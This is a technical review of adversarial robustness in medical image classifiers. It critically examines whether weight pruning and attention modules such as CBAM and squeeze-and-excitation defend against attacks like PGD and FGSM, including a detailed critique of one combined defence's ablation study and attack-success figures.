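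Another HYDRA experiment shows that deleting weights can create robustness if adversarial examples are used to choose which ones to delete. Sehwag and colleagues took an ordinarily trained VGG16 with 95% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under PGD. They searched for the half of its weights that best resisted attack and deleted the rest, without changing the remaining ones. The pruned network had 43.5% accuracy under PGD, not far below the 51.9% of the adversarially trained network. The search is a kind of adversarial training. Magnitude pruning does not use adversarial examples, so this result does not support using it as a defence.

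### The 2024 benchmark

Studies of adversarial pruning used different networks and attacks, so their results were hard to compare. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, found 26 methods, only nine of which had been tested with AutoAttack. They reran the 11 methods with usable code on two architectures and two datasets, and tested the networks with AutoAttack at 8/255.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.7 to 6.4 points below comparable PGD figures in the original papers. A stronger attack explains at least part of the gap. The rest may come from retraining the networks and, in some cases, from slight differences in sparsity.

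The benchmark also includes the dense networks that some of the methods start from. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, both clean and under AutoAttack, for unstructured pruning. HARP learns how many weights to remove from each layer, and PwoA trains the pruned network to imitate the dense network's outputs.

| Method and network | Dense | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
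| HARP, ResNet-18 | 81.3 / 49.5 | 83.4 / 45.4 | 83.4 / 45.7 | 83.1 / 45.5 |
| HYDRA, ResNet-18 | 79.3 / 46.9 | 76.7 / 43.3 | 76.2 / 42.5 | 72.2 / 38.8 |
| HYDRA, VGG16 | 78.1 / 42.8 | 78.3 / 43.8 | 76.6 / 42.6 | 70.6 / 35.6 |
| PwoA, ResNet-18 | 81.3 / 49.5 | 83.3 / 45.4 | 82.6 / 41.3 | 76.3 / 29.0 |

Five pruning methods can be compared with a dense network, each on two architectures. Pruning to 90% sparsity lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in nine of these ten cases. The exception was HYDRA on VGG16, which gained one point. On ResNet-18, HARP raised accuracy on clean images by two points but lowered accuracy under attack by four.

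On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, robust accuracy rose in four of the eight available comparisons at the same sparsity. Three of the gains were below one point, and the fourth was 3.3 points. Piras and colleagues had trouble training several methods on SVHN, so they drew their main conclusions from CIFAR-10.

Robust accuracy depended considerably on how a method distributed pruning across layers. Magnitude pruning that removed 99% of the weights from every layer of a ResNet-18 left 30.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A rule that needed little compute and varied the share removed from each layer raised this to 37.0%, better than several more elaborate methods. The ranking of methods also depended on the perturbation budget. Among the three leading methods, HARP did best against small perturbations and HYDRA against large ones, while FlyingBird led only around the standard budget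 of 8/255.

Recent work has made small improvements to adversarial pruning. Choosing weights by importance score can be unstable, because a slight change in the scores can change many of the weights that are kept. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this. At each step, it shifts the scores slightly in the direction that most increases the loss on adversarial examples, calculates the update from there, and then removes the shift. This steers the search toward scores where small changes have less effect. *S2AP* applies a similar technique to the weights during fine-tuning.

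When used with HARP to remove 90% of a ResNet-18's weights, the method raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 49.5% to 50.3%. Most gains on that dataset were around one point. Results varied more on SVHN, where the same wide ResNet lost 5 points at one sparsity and gained 11 at another. These figures compare one way of pruning with another, so they do not show that a pruned network is more robust than a dense one.

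### Why removing filters may differ from removing weights

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect some kinds of pruning to weaken resistance to attack. A network is easy to compress when a few filters or neurons hold most of the total weight. But that concentration also makes the network very sensitive in a few directions, which an attacker can exploit.

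Two layers that lose the same number of weights can differ in their sensitivity to attack, depending on where the remaining weights are. Suppose a layer has 16 neurons with 16 weights each, all equal to 1/16, so that the squares of the weights add up to 1. If an attacker shifts every input by at most ε, each neuron's output can move by at most ε. Suppose pruning then leaves 64 weights, which are enlarged to 1/8 so that their squares still add up to 1. If these weights belong to four complete neurons, each of those neurons' outputs can move by up to 2ε. If they are spread over all 16 neurons, with four weights each, an output can move by only ε/2.

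The bound that Barsbey and colleagues derived rises when fewer neurons dominate a layer and falls when each neuron relies on fewer inputs, so it is compatible with the gains that Guo and colleagues found from removing individual weights. It is only an upper bound, and it compares layers of equal total weight. The danger comes from training that concentrates the weight in a few neurons before pruning, or from retraining that enlarges the weights of the remaining neurons afterward. Deleting a neuron does not by itself make the others more sensitive.

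In most of the experiments, Barsbey and colleagues varied how compressible a network was without pruning it. They used a training penalty to concentrate the weight in fewer filters, then attacked the networks with AutoPGD, a self-adjusting version of PGD. More compressible networks were easier to fool, including after adversarial training. The same happened with vision transformers.

They also pruned filters from two adversarially trained ResNet-18s, one ordinary and one trained to be compressible. The compressible network retained accuracy better as more filters were removed, but it never matched the unpruned ordinary network, either on clean images or under attack. Fine-tuning did not remove the problem, and robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy during fine-tuning.

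The fragility also carried over to a new task. Barsbey and colleagues trained compressible ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, then replaced the last layer and trained only the new one on CIFAR-10. The more compressible the original network was, the less robust the new classifier was. Medical developers reuse public weights in a similar way, though they usually retrain more than the last layer. A compressed starting network could therefore pass on a weakness that accuracy on clean medical images would not reveal.

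## Attention modules and resistance to attack

Unlike pruning, an attention module adapts to each image by computing new factors to rescale the network's features. Developers usually add these modules to raise accuracy on clean images, but under the texture account, they might also make a network harder to fool.

### How the modules rescale features

Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, introduced the convolutional block attention module. It multiplies a layer's stack of feature maps, or channels, first by one factor per channel and then by one factor per location:

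F′ = M_c(F) ⊗ F

F″ = M_s(F′) ⊗ F′

Here F is the stack of maps and ⊗ is multiplication element by element. The module computes the factors as follows:

M_c(F) = σ(MLP(AvgPool(F)) + MLP(MaxPool(F)))

M_s(F′) = σ(f([AvgPool(F′); MaxPool(F′)]))

1. For each channel, take the average and the maximum over all locations. This gives two lists with one number per channel.
2. Pass each list through the same small two-layer network (MLP). Its first layer shrinks the list by a reduction ratio r, usually 16, and its second layer restores the original length.
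3. Add the two results and apply the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a factor between 0 and 1. Multiply each channel by its factor.
4. At each location of the rescaled maps, take the average and the maximum over all channels. This gives two maps.
5. Slide a single seven-by-seven filter f over the two maps, apply the sigmoid again, and multiply every channel at each location by the result.

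The module is small. With 512 channels and r = 16, the two layers of the MLP have 32,768 weights and the spatial filter has 98. Training adjusts these weights along with the rest of the network, using only the image labels and no annotations of where the lesion is.

Woo and colleagues added an attention module to every block of a ResNet-50. The network's error on ImageNet fell from 24.6% to 22.7%, while its number of weights rose from 25.6 million to 28.1 million. In heatmaps, the modified networks appeared to rely more on the object in the picture. Woo and colleagues conjectured that the gain in accuracy came from suppressing irrelevant clutter, but this conjecture did not address resistance to attack.

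*Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) had already introduced a simpler module, which is CBAM's channel step without the maximum. Because it has only channel factors, it can weaken a feature across the whole image but not in a single region. The bottleneck attention module (BAM), from the same group as CBAM, computes channel and location factors in parallel and adds them before the sigmoid. It then adds the rescaled features to the original ones, so the overall factor lies between 1 and 2 and no feature is weakened.

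Soft attention computes a weight for each location. In *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wasserman (2022) placed a soft attention block near the end of a network and joined the block's output to a copy of its input. The final layer therefore still receives the original features, including those the block weakened.

### Other things called attention

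Vision transformers, such as the malaria classifier Swin-Tiny, use attention between image patches as their main operation. An attention module is a small addition to a mainly convolutional network, so evidence about transformers does not apply to attention modules.

That evidence is also mixed. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EasyRobust*, trained many networks adversarially on ImageNet and tested them with AutoAttack at 4/255. The small transformer ViT-S/16 reached 39.2% robust accuracy, compared with 34.9% for ResNet-50, but the transformers were trained for 300 epochs and the convolutional networks for 90. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy to 44.1% in the same test by adding squeeze-and-excitation and changing the network's proportions, first layers and activation function. A transformer with as many weights, trained by another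 group, reached 41.8%. Without adversarial training, PGD can reduce a transformer's accuracy to zero, as the malaria study found.

A saliency map is a measurement that a researcher makes on a finished network. The most common kind, Grad-CAM, takes the maps Aₖ from the last convolutional layer and calculates how strongly the score of the correct class responds to each one:

aₖ = average over all locations of ∂(class score)/∂Aₖ

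map = ReLU(Σₖ aₖAₖ)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The resulting map shows which regions supported the prediction, but drawing it does not change the network. The factors in an attention module affect the prediction because they rescale the features that later layers receive.

Attention supervision trains a network to rely on chosen regions by adding a penalty to the loss when the saliency map highlights areas outside them. It does not require an attention module, so a developer can use either or both.

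### The narrowing argument

The argument for attention as a defence rests on three premises, all doubtful: the module narrows the region of the image the network uses, changes outside that region are then harmless, and so an attacker needs a larger change to fool the network.

CBAM's spatial step can weaken a region's influence but can't remove it entirely, because the step uses a sigmoid, which never reaches zero. A location with a value of −2 before the sigmoid keeps 12% of its strength, and later layers can amplify what remains. Many medical papers nevertheless assume that the module narrows the region the network uses. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026), for instance, describes the spatial step as picking out the tumour and suppressing the background and skull.

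The module's position also matters. In the brain tumour network, CBAM comes after the last convolutional layer, which leaves the filters learned from ImageNet undisturbed. By that stage, each location in the feature maps combines information from a large part of the image, and in a ResNet-50 from nearly all of it. Even if the module keeps only the features at the tumour's location, those features still depend on pixels outside the tumour.

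**Changes elsewhere are then harmless.** This would be true if the factors were fixed. CBAM computes them from the image, so an attacker who changes the image changes them too. If a feature a is multiplied by a factor g, the product rule gives the gradient that the attacker can follow:

∇(g·a) = g·∇a + a·∇g

Narrowing makes the first term small wherever g is small. The attention module adds the second term.

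Suppose a lesion produces a feature of 2, the module multiplies it by a factor σ(u), and the network diagnoses disease if the product exceeds 1. On the original image, u is 2, so the factor is 0.88 and the product is 1.76. If u depends on 1,000 background pixels with weights of 0.2 or −0.2, an attacker can lower it by 3 by changing each of those pixels by 0.015, or about four grey levels, without altering the lesion. The factor then falls to 0.27 and the product to 0.54, so the diagnosis changes to "healthy".

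CBAM's channel factors are vulnerable to this kind of attack because they depend on averages and maxima over the whole map. The maximum can come from a single location far from the lesion.

Vaishnavi and colleagues (2020), cited in *Impact of Attention on Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Agrawal, Sonbhadra and colleagues, 2021), used a mask that the attacker could not influence. They blanked out the background before training and classification and found that robustness improved. This supports narrowing what the classifier sees, but not using attention modules to do it. In a hospital, something would also have to produce the mask, and an attacker can fool a segmentation network as well.

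**The attacker needs a larger change.** Under an L∞ budget, FGSM and PGD alter nearly every pixel, including those in the lesion, so protecting the background does not limit what the attacker can do to the lesion. Even if attention narrowed the model's focus perfectly to a tenth of the pixels, the threefold gain estimated earlier would raise the required change to only about three grey levels, which is still hard to see.

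The argument is somewhat stronger for an attack that can change only the background, such as a sticker placed beside a mole. Few studies of medical images test such attacks.

### An attack confined to the lesion

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, built an attack that perturbs only the lesion. A segmentation network marks the lesion, a second network (the generator) produces a perturbation, and the attack removes any part of the perturbation outside the marked area. They trained the generator to raise the classification loss, to change the surrogate's Grad-CAM map as much as possible, and to preserve the image's fine texture so that the perturbation is hard to notice.

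Li and colleagues generated adversarial images on each of four surrogate networks (VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet and Inception_V3), then tested them on the other three and on an average of the networks' outputs. Their attack had a mean success rate of 55% across these transfer tests on skin images in seven classes. The best of six other attacks reached 39% and PGD reached 23%, although both could alter the whole image.

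LatAtk's advantage was smaller in other tests. On retinal photographs in five classes, it averaged 90% and the best competing method 83%. When Li and colleagues reduced the skin task to two classes, benign and malignant, the figures were 37% and 36%. The skin results are easier to interpret than the retinal ones, because Li and colleagues describe training the segmentation network only on outlines of skin lesions, and it is unclear what such a network would mark on a retina.

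Two details make the absolute rates uncertain. The paper gives the budget as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. Its success rate also includes images that the target misclassified before the attack, as long as the surrogate had classified them correctly. The targets misclassified 9% to 13% of clean skin images, so some of the weaker attacks may have achieved very little.

Li and colleagues also ran an ablation without the segmentation step, so that the perturbation could cover the whole image, and the attack's average success rate fell. The generator probably trained better when it had a smaller area to work on. The drop cannot mean that the background protects the network, since an attacker who can change every pixel can still change only the lesion.

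None of the target networks had an attention module, so the study does not measure how well one would resist attack. It does show that an attacker can succeed by altering only the lesion. A module that worked exactly as described in the narrowing argument would leave the lesion open to attack and make the network depend on it more.

### Soft attention on three medical tasks

Wasserman ran the most direct medical test of an attention module under white-box attack. The tasks were classifying skin lesions in HAM10000, detecting diabetic retinopathy in the Kaggle photographs and detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in ChestX-ray14. For each task, Wasserman trained a ResNet-50 and an InceptionResNetV2, each with and without soft attention, starting from ImageNet weights. The soft attention block added less than 1.3% to the number of weights in ResNet-50. Wasserman then attacked each network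 with L∞ PGD computed on that same network, at a series of increasing perturbation budgets.

| Task | ResNet-50: effect of attention | InceptionResNetV2: effect of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | More accurate at every budget from 0.00125 | Nearly the same, slightly better |
| Diabetic retinopathy | More accurate beyond 0.02 | Nearly the same, slightly worse |
| Pneumothorax | 1 to 2 points less accurate, equal at 0.32 | Much less accurate |

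Attention improved robustness most clearly on skin images. Without an attack, the plain ResNet-50 was more accurate than the version with attention (90.5% compared with 88.0%), but it was worse than guessing at a perturbation budget of 0.005 and had 0% accuracy at 0.01. The version with attention still did better than guessing at 0.01. On retinal photographs, attention lowered clean accuracy from 83.2% to 81.8% and helped only once both networks had begun to fail.

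Attention reduced robustness most clearly on X-rays. InceptionResNetV2 with attention fell below chance at attack budgets above 0.00125, while the plain version remained usable at 0.005. For ResNet-50 on the same task, Wasserman predicts that attention would improve robustness at budgets above 0.32, but this extrapolates beyond the measurements.

Wasserman's abstract reports that attention raises robust accuracy "by up to 16%" in typical cases and by up to 2,700% in extreme ones. The second figure is a relative increase, to 28 times the original value. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the plain network's accuracy must have been below 3.6%. If it was 0.5%, the network with attention had 14%. The paper does not identify the test behind the figure. The nearest match is the retinal ResNet-50 at the largest budget, 0.32, where attention made accuracy more than 20 times higher. If the plain network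 had classified no images correctly, as on skin images at 0.01, the percentage increase would have been infinite.

The attack budgets are puzzling. On a 0-to-1 scale, 0.32 is 82 grey levels, a change anyone could see. Yet both pneumothorax ResNet-50s kept 80.5% accuracy at that budget, whereas Ma and colleagues had reduced a ResNet-50 for the same disease to 0% at 1/255. The pixel scale may explain the difference. Wasserman used TensorFlow's version of ResNet-50, whose standard preprocessing leaves pixels on a 0-to-255 scale, where 0.32 is a third of a grey level. If the budgets were on that scale, the 20-fold gain comes from a perturbation so small that saving the image would erase it. Otherwise, the attack on the X-ray networks hardly worked. Identical accuracy could also mean that both networks were giving the same answer for almost every image.

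Wasserman's saliency maps are directly relevant to the narrowing argument. Attention made both architectures' maps for chest X-rays much more concentrated, and ResNet-50's typically focused on a single region. Yet X-rays were the only task on which attention made neither architecture more robust, and InceptionResNetV2 became much easier to fool.

The results for the other tasks also show no consistent mechanism. Attacks left the ResNet-50 maps for skin and retinal images unchanged, with or without attention, even when the diagnosis changed. In InceptionResNetV2, attacks almost inverted some of these maps. Wasserman concludes that soft attention is usually beneficial or at least harmless. Support for this conclusion is thin, because two of the six comparisons showed gains, one showed a large loss, and Wasserman reports no repeated training runs.

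### CBAM in white-box and transfer tests

Agrawal and colleagues compared a plain ResNet-50 with one containing CBAM on three sets of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes). They had expected attention to improve robustness. They computed adversarial images on each ResNet and on a VGG-16, then tested both ResNets on the resulting images. The table gives percentage accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. The attack is white-box when the images were computed on the network being tested.

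| Images computed on | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, CBAM | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, CBAM | Fashion-MNIST, plain | Fashion-MNIST, CBAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 13.6 | 37.6 | 13.4 | 18.3 | 42.4 | 38.3 |
| ResNet-50 with CBAM | 42.5 | 0.4 | 21.3 | 19.3 | 69.3 | 17.6 |
| VGG-16 | 25.6 | 28.1 | 16.2 | 15.7 | 58.8 | 54.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the plain and CBAM networks each classified more images correctly when the attack was computed on the other network, mostly because the surrogate and target did not match. With attacks computed on the plain network, accuracy was 13.6% for the plain network and 37.6% for the CBAM network. With attacks computed on the CBAM network, the CBAM network's accuracy was only 0.37%, while the plain network's was even higher than 37.6%. The first comparison alone would suggest that CBAM nearly triples robustness, and the second would suggest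 the opposite. With VGG-16 as a common surrogate, the two networks were almost equal.

The CBAM network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 80.4% in the white-box results and 74.5% in the transfer results, so the tests may have used different copies of it. That could not account for a 37-point gap under attack.

FGSM exaggerates the difference between the networks in the white-box test too. The CBAM network's accuracy rose from 0.4% to 6.9% as the budget grew from 0.05 to 0.3, which suggests that the single step was overshooting. The networks barely differed under PGD, which after five steps had fooled the plain network on 99.98% of the CIFAR-10 images and the CBAM network on all of them.

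CIFAR-100 was the exception. After 20 steps of PGD, the plain network classified no images correctly, while the CBAM network classified 2.8% correctly. After five steps, the figures were 0.2% and 12.6%. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that attention might help when there are many classes. If so, it would help little in medical tasks with two to seven classes.

The transfer results cast doubt on even this gain. FGSM images from the plain network and VGG-16 reduced the CBAM network to 18.3% and 15.7%, both lower than the 19.3% from its own gradients, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Under PGD the white-box attack was stronger, but after five steps it beat the transfer attack from the plain network by less than three points. A better attack might well have removed the remaining 2.8%.

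Agrawal and colleagues used a PGD budget of 0.2, or 51 grey levels, with steps of 0.01. Testing at such a large budget can show that a network has no robustness, but not which of two networks fails first at the small budgets that matter for medical images.

### Squeeze-and-excitation under adversarial training

All the networks above had standard training, which leaves little robustness for a module to improve. Adversarially trained networks make a better test because their robust accuracy is well above zero, but the results for squeeze-and-excitation conflict.

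*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found that the standard module and all its published variants made adversarially trained networks less robust. Peng and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet in 2023, but Mao and colleagues again found a loss of robustness in 2025. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first on clean images and then under attack.

| Study and network | Without the module | With the module | Attack |
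|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, ResNet-50, ImageNet, r = 4 | 56.1 / 30.6 | 57.8 / 32.6 | PGD, 10 steps, 4/255 |
| Peng and colleagues, WRN-22-10, CIFAR-10, r = 4 | 83.8 / 48.4 | 86.8 / 49.1 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
| Peng and colleagues, WRN-22-10, CIFAR-10, r = 64 | 83.8 / 48.4 | 82.9 / 47.4 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
| Mao and colleagues, ResNet-50, ImageNet | 65.1 / 34.9 | 66.7 / 33.6 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
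| Mao and colleagues, ResNet-101, ImageNet | 69.5 / 41.0 | 71.1 / 37.2 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |

Peng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the reduction ratio r. The 2022 study used only r = 16, and a higher ratio gives the module fewer weights. To test this explanation, Peng and colleagues trained a wide ResNet, WRN-22-10, on CIFAR-10 at six ratios. Robust accuracy was 49.1% at ratios of 2, 4 and 8, fell to 48.9% at 16, and dropped below the plain network's 48.4% at 32 and 64.

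Despite this trend, the ratio alone cannot explain why the earlier study found a loss at r = 16, because Peng and colleagues still measured a gain of half a point at that setting. All the effects in their experiment were also below one point.

The studies' ImageNet experiments also differ in at least two other ways, the adversarial training and the attack. Peng and colleagues compared individual changes using a fast form of adversarial training and a ten-step PGD attack, while Mao and colleagues used their standard adversarial training and AutoAttack. If the module makes gradients less useful to PGD, a stronger attack could turn an apparent gain into a loss. Peng and colleagues did run AutoAttack on ImageNet, but only after combining squeeze-and-excitation with their other changes, so that network's 9-point gain is weak evidence of the module's own effect.

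Mao and colleagues tested 5,000 images, so the 1.34-point loss in ResNet-50 is 67 images and might vary between training runs. The 3.86-point loss in ResNet-101 is harder to attribute to chance. The module raised clean accuracy by about 1.6 points in both networks, so a developer who checked only clean images would see an improvement.

Squeeze-and-excitation has no location factors, so these results do not test spatial narrowing. They do show that a module's effect on an adversarially trained network is small and can be positive or negative. Adversarial training itself makes a difference of tens of points.

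### Recent claims for medical networks

In *DFU-GCNet*, Bhuiyan, Rahman and colleagues (2026) claim robustness for a network that detects diabetic foot ulcers in photographs of skin. The network uses global context blocks for attention. Each block averages the features over all locations, using weights that add up to 1, passes the average through a small network and adds the result to every location. Because the block adds to the features instead of multiplying them, it cannot directly suppress the background.

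The network was 97.16% accurate on clean images. FGSM reduced this to 96.21% at a budget of 0.02 and to 94.79% at 0.03. Bhuiyan and colleagues write that this resilience "confirms" that the attention forces the network to learn medically relevant structures.

The experiment cannot support that conclusion. The test set had 211 images, so the two drops correspond to two and five additional errors. FGSM was the only attack, and a network can withstand it and still fail completely under PGD, as the malaria classifier did. Bhuiyan and colleagues also did not attack an ordinary network or a version of their own without the global context blocks, so even if the robustness were real, there would be no reason to credit it to attention.

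The pixel scale of the budgets is also uncertain. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.60 made the network misclassify only one more image. On a 0-to-1 scale, noise that strong would obscure most of the picture. If the pixels were normalised in the usual way for ImageNet, a budget of 0.02 would be only about one grey level.

*Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (2026) adds random filters and noise to its attention blocks. A proper test of this defense would need an attack that averages gradients over many random draws. The training procedure also generates adversarial examples, so a comparison with an ordinarily trained network would not isolate the effect of the attention blocks or the noise.

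Hossain, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning To Focus*, use attention supervision without a module. A pretrained segmentation network, which they do not retrain, outlines the relevant anatomy in each training image. They then compare the average value of the classifier's Grad-CAM map inside the outline, A_fg, with the average outside it, A_bg, and add a penalty to the loss:

R = max(0, A_bg − A_fg)

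The penalty is zero whenever the map's average inside the anatomy is at least as high as its average outside. This leniency is deliberate, because the surroundings can help with a diagnosis and the outlines are often rough. But it means the penalty narrows the network's focus only weakly. For example, if the anatomy covers a tenth of the image and the map averages 0.30 inside it and 0.25 outside, the penalty is zero even though 88% of the map's total lies in the background.

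To test robustness, Hossain and colleagues change the brightness and contrast of chest X-rays and add blur and random noise. These are sensible checks for a network that will receive images from different scanners, but they provide little evidence about resistance to attacks, because ordinary distortions do not follow the network's gradient. In the two-weight classifier described earlier, FGSM lowers the score by 7ε, whereas brightening both pixels by ε lowers it by only ε. An attacker could also target the anatomy that the supervision has trained the network to use.

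## The combined defence and what its ablation study shows

Chen and colleagues accepted Ma and colleagues' two-part explanation of why medical networks are fragile and tried to fix both problems. They added CBAM to a ResNet-34 so that it would rely less on irrelevant texture, and they removed 20% of its convolutional weights because they thought the network was too large for medical tasks. On chest X-rays, they report a "defense rate" (the share of adversarial images that did not fool the finished network) of up to 77.18% against PGD and 69.49% against DeepFool. They also ran an ablation study, testing the network with one change, both or neither to find out how much each contributed.

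### Six versions of one network

All six versions started from a ResNet-34 with ImageNet weights. Chen and colleagues trained networks for 300 to 500 epochs on each of three tasks: grading diabetic retinopathy in the Kaggle photographs, recognising chest diseases in the NIH X-rays and classifying skin lesions in HAM10000. The versions were:

- the plain ResNet-34
- a pruned ResNet-34
- a ResNet-34 with self-attention, which recomputes the features at each location as a weighted mix of the features at all locations
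- a ResNet-34 with BAM
- a ResNet-34 with CBAM in its basic building block
- a ResNet-34 with both CBAM and pruning, the proposed defence

They pruned by magnitude in every convolutional layer rather than removing whole filters, because deleting a filter also disturbs the next layer. They do not report how long they retrained the pruned networks.

The clean accuracies are hard to interpret. One X-ray can show several diseases, and Chen and colleagues do not explain when they count such an image as correct. Their plain network's 97.71% on retinal photographs is also unusually high compared with the 83.2% that Wasserman's ResNet-50 reached on photographs from the same competition. Chen and colleagues say that they did not train on any image they used for an attack, but not whether they trained on other images of the same patients.

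### How the attacks were run

Chen and colleagues attacked the plain ResNet-34 with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and JSMA, then tested the other networks only on the images that had fooled it. The 100% attack success rate on the plain network therefore results from this selection and doesn't measure its robustness. They chose ResNet-34 as the surrogate because they expected attacks to transfer best between networks with similar structures. By the same reasoning, a version that differs more from ResNet-34 will look more robust, whether or not the difference protects it.

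The attack settings add to the uncertainty. FGSM had a budget of 0.01, but PGD's step size alone was 0.05. If PGD had the same budget, its first step would have pushed almost every pixel to the limit, and later steps could only have flipped pixels from one limit to the other. If its budget was much larger, the changes may have been visible.

DeepFool's overshoot of 9 is also far from the usual 0.02, which is the default in both CleverHans, a software library of attacks, and THU-ML's *Source code for ares.attack.deepfool*. CleverHans applies the overshoot as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did, so a value of 9 would make the perturbation ten times as large before it clips the pixels to their valid range. A larger step is reasonable in a transfer test because it moves the image well beyond the surrogate's boundary.

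### The missing control

The comparison lacks a second plain ResNet-34 trained the same way from a different random seed. The seed determines the starting values of the new last layer, the order of the training images and their random augmentations. Since this second network would have neither pruning nor attention, any resistance it showed would come from being a different network.

Researchers have used such controls since at least 2016, when *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* measured transfer between two copies of Inception-v3, trained on ImageNet, that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) found that networks with the same architecture, training and accuracy had different vulnerable spots when their starting weights differed.

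Unmodified networks can resist transferred images very well. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) ran PGD on networks that compare satellite images taken at different times. The attack succeeded 88.11% of the time on the network used to compute it, but an average of only 4.43% of the time on the others. By Chen and colleagues' measure, those other networks would have a defence rate of about 95%. The networks had different architectures, however, so two copies of ResNet-34 would probably share more adversarial examples.

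The closest medical evidence suggests that the control's result would depend on the type of image. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, when undefended networks shared an architecture and ImageNet weights, transferred attacks defeated the retinal networks completely but the X-ray networks only partly. The attacks were weaker on both when the architectures differed. A second ResNet-34 might therefore resist few attacks on retinal images but many on X-rays, and a different architecture would resist more on both.

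This could also explain why attacks on the modified networks succeeded more often on retinal images than on X-rays in the 2021 study. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to uneven classes, scarce data and complex texture, but attacks on the undefended networks also succeeded more often on retinal images.

### The pruning sweep

Before the ablation, Chen and colleagues varied the amount of pruning and tested each pruned network on adversarial images computed on the unpruned one. They labelled the steps 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, but their parameter counts show that each step removed that percentage of the weights left by the previous step. The X-ray network went from 21.28 million weights to 17.03, 10.22, 4.07 and 0.83 million. The second step left 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the original weights, the third 19% and the fourth about 4%.

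The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rates in per cent. The accuracy of each unpruned network is in brackets.

| Images | Stated pruning rate | Weights left | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (92.8) | 20% | 80% | 93.1 | 91.4 | 45.5 | 96.9 | 20.1 |
| | 40% | 48% | 93.0 | 93.0 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 20.5 |
| | 60% | 19% | 92.7 | 92.6 | 43.9 | 90.0 | 20.4 |
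| | 80% | 4% | 93.2 | 94.2 | 44.2 | 96.8 | 20.9 |
| Chest X-ray (88.7) | 20% | 80% | 81.7 | 81.2 | 43.5 | 89.0 | 65.1 |
| | 40% | 48% | 76.9 | 75.4 | 19.7 | 93.5 | 8.5 |
| | 60% | 19% | 26.8 | 26.1 | 20.9 | 88.7 | 10.3 |
| | 80% | 4% | 23.6 | 17.7 | 27.0 | 79.7 | 2.9 |
| Retina (97.7) | 20% | 80% | 97.5 | 82.4 | 76.3 | 67.9 | 85.1 |
| | 40% | 48% | 94.9 | 51.5 | 40.5 | 97.9 | 61.5 |
| | 60% | 19% | 10.3 | 26.2 | 41.1 | 98.4 | 11.6 |
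| | 80% | 4% | 10.0 | 15.4 | 30.3 | 90.0 | 6.2 |
| Skin (86.1) | 20% | 80% | 82.4 | 79.0 | 52.9 | 97.2 | 50.0 |
| | 40% | 48% | 14.0 | 47.7 | 34.4 | 82.8 | 41.6 |
| | 60% | 19% | 9.6 | 51.9 | 47.8 | 89.9 | 56.2 |
| | 80% | 4% | 9.1 | 55.4 | 32.9 | 96.8 | 39.7 |

The CIFAR-10 results are the easiest to interpret because accuracy stayed near 93% throughout. The success rate of Carlini-Wagner images fell from 100% to 45.5% after pruning removed a fifth of the weights, and was still 44.2% with only 4% of the weights left. The rate for JSMA stayed between 20% and 21% at every pruning step. A simple explanation is that every pruned network differed from the surrogate, which was enough to defeat most images from these two attacks. If pruning worked by removing redundant weights, removing 96% of the weights should have had a different effect from removing a fifth. FGSM and PGD images still fooled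 the pruned networks most of the time.

On handwritten digits, heavier pruning reduced success under FGSM from 66% at the first step to 41% at the last, and under PGD from 94% to 63%. Under Carlini-Wagner, however, success rose from 10.5% to 58.9%.

The medical networks lost accuracy as pruning increased. Chen and colleagues infer that these networks had fewer redundant weights because the medical tasks were more complex. This contradicts their reason for pruning, that networks designed for photographs have too many weights for medical images.

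Poor retraining is another possible cause of the collapse. Merkle and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 to a sixteenth of its weights without losing accuracy on photographs, but the skin network, with almost half of its weights left, was about as accurate as guessing among seven classes. If the medical networks had too little retraining, the sweep is weak evidence of how many weights their tasks need.

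### Low attack success on a broken network

With 4% of its weights left, the X-ray network classified 23.62% of clean images correctly, yet the reported attack success rates were only 17.71% for FGSM and 2.90% for JSMA. If success means a wrong diagnosis, these figures are almost impossible, because the attacks would have had to correct most of the network's mistakes. Out of 1,000 X-rays, the plain network classified about 887 correctly and the pruned one about 236. Even if all 236 were among the 887, the pruned network would misclassify 651 of those 887 images, or 73%, before any attack.

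Several other definitions are possible, and Chen and colleagues do not say which they used.

One option is to measure the share of attacked images that the pruned network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards. For the X-ray network, this share could not exceed 236 out of 887, or about 27%. FGSM's 17.71% is within that limit, but PGD's 79.73% is not.

If the denominator includes only images that the pruned network classified correctly at first, any rate is possible, but it would describe about a quarter of the X-rays and a tenth of the retinal photographs.

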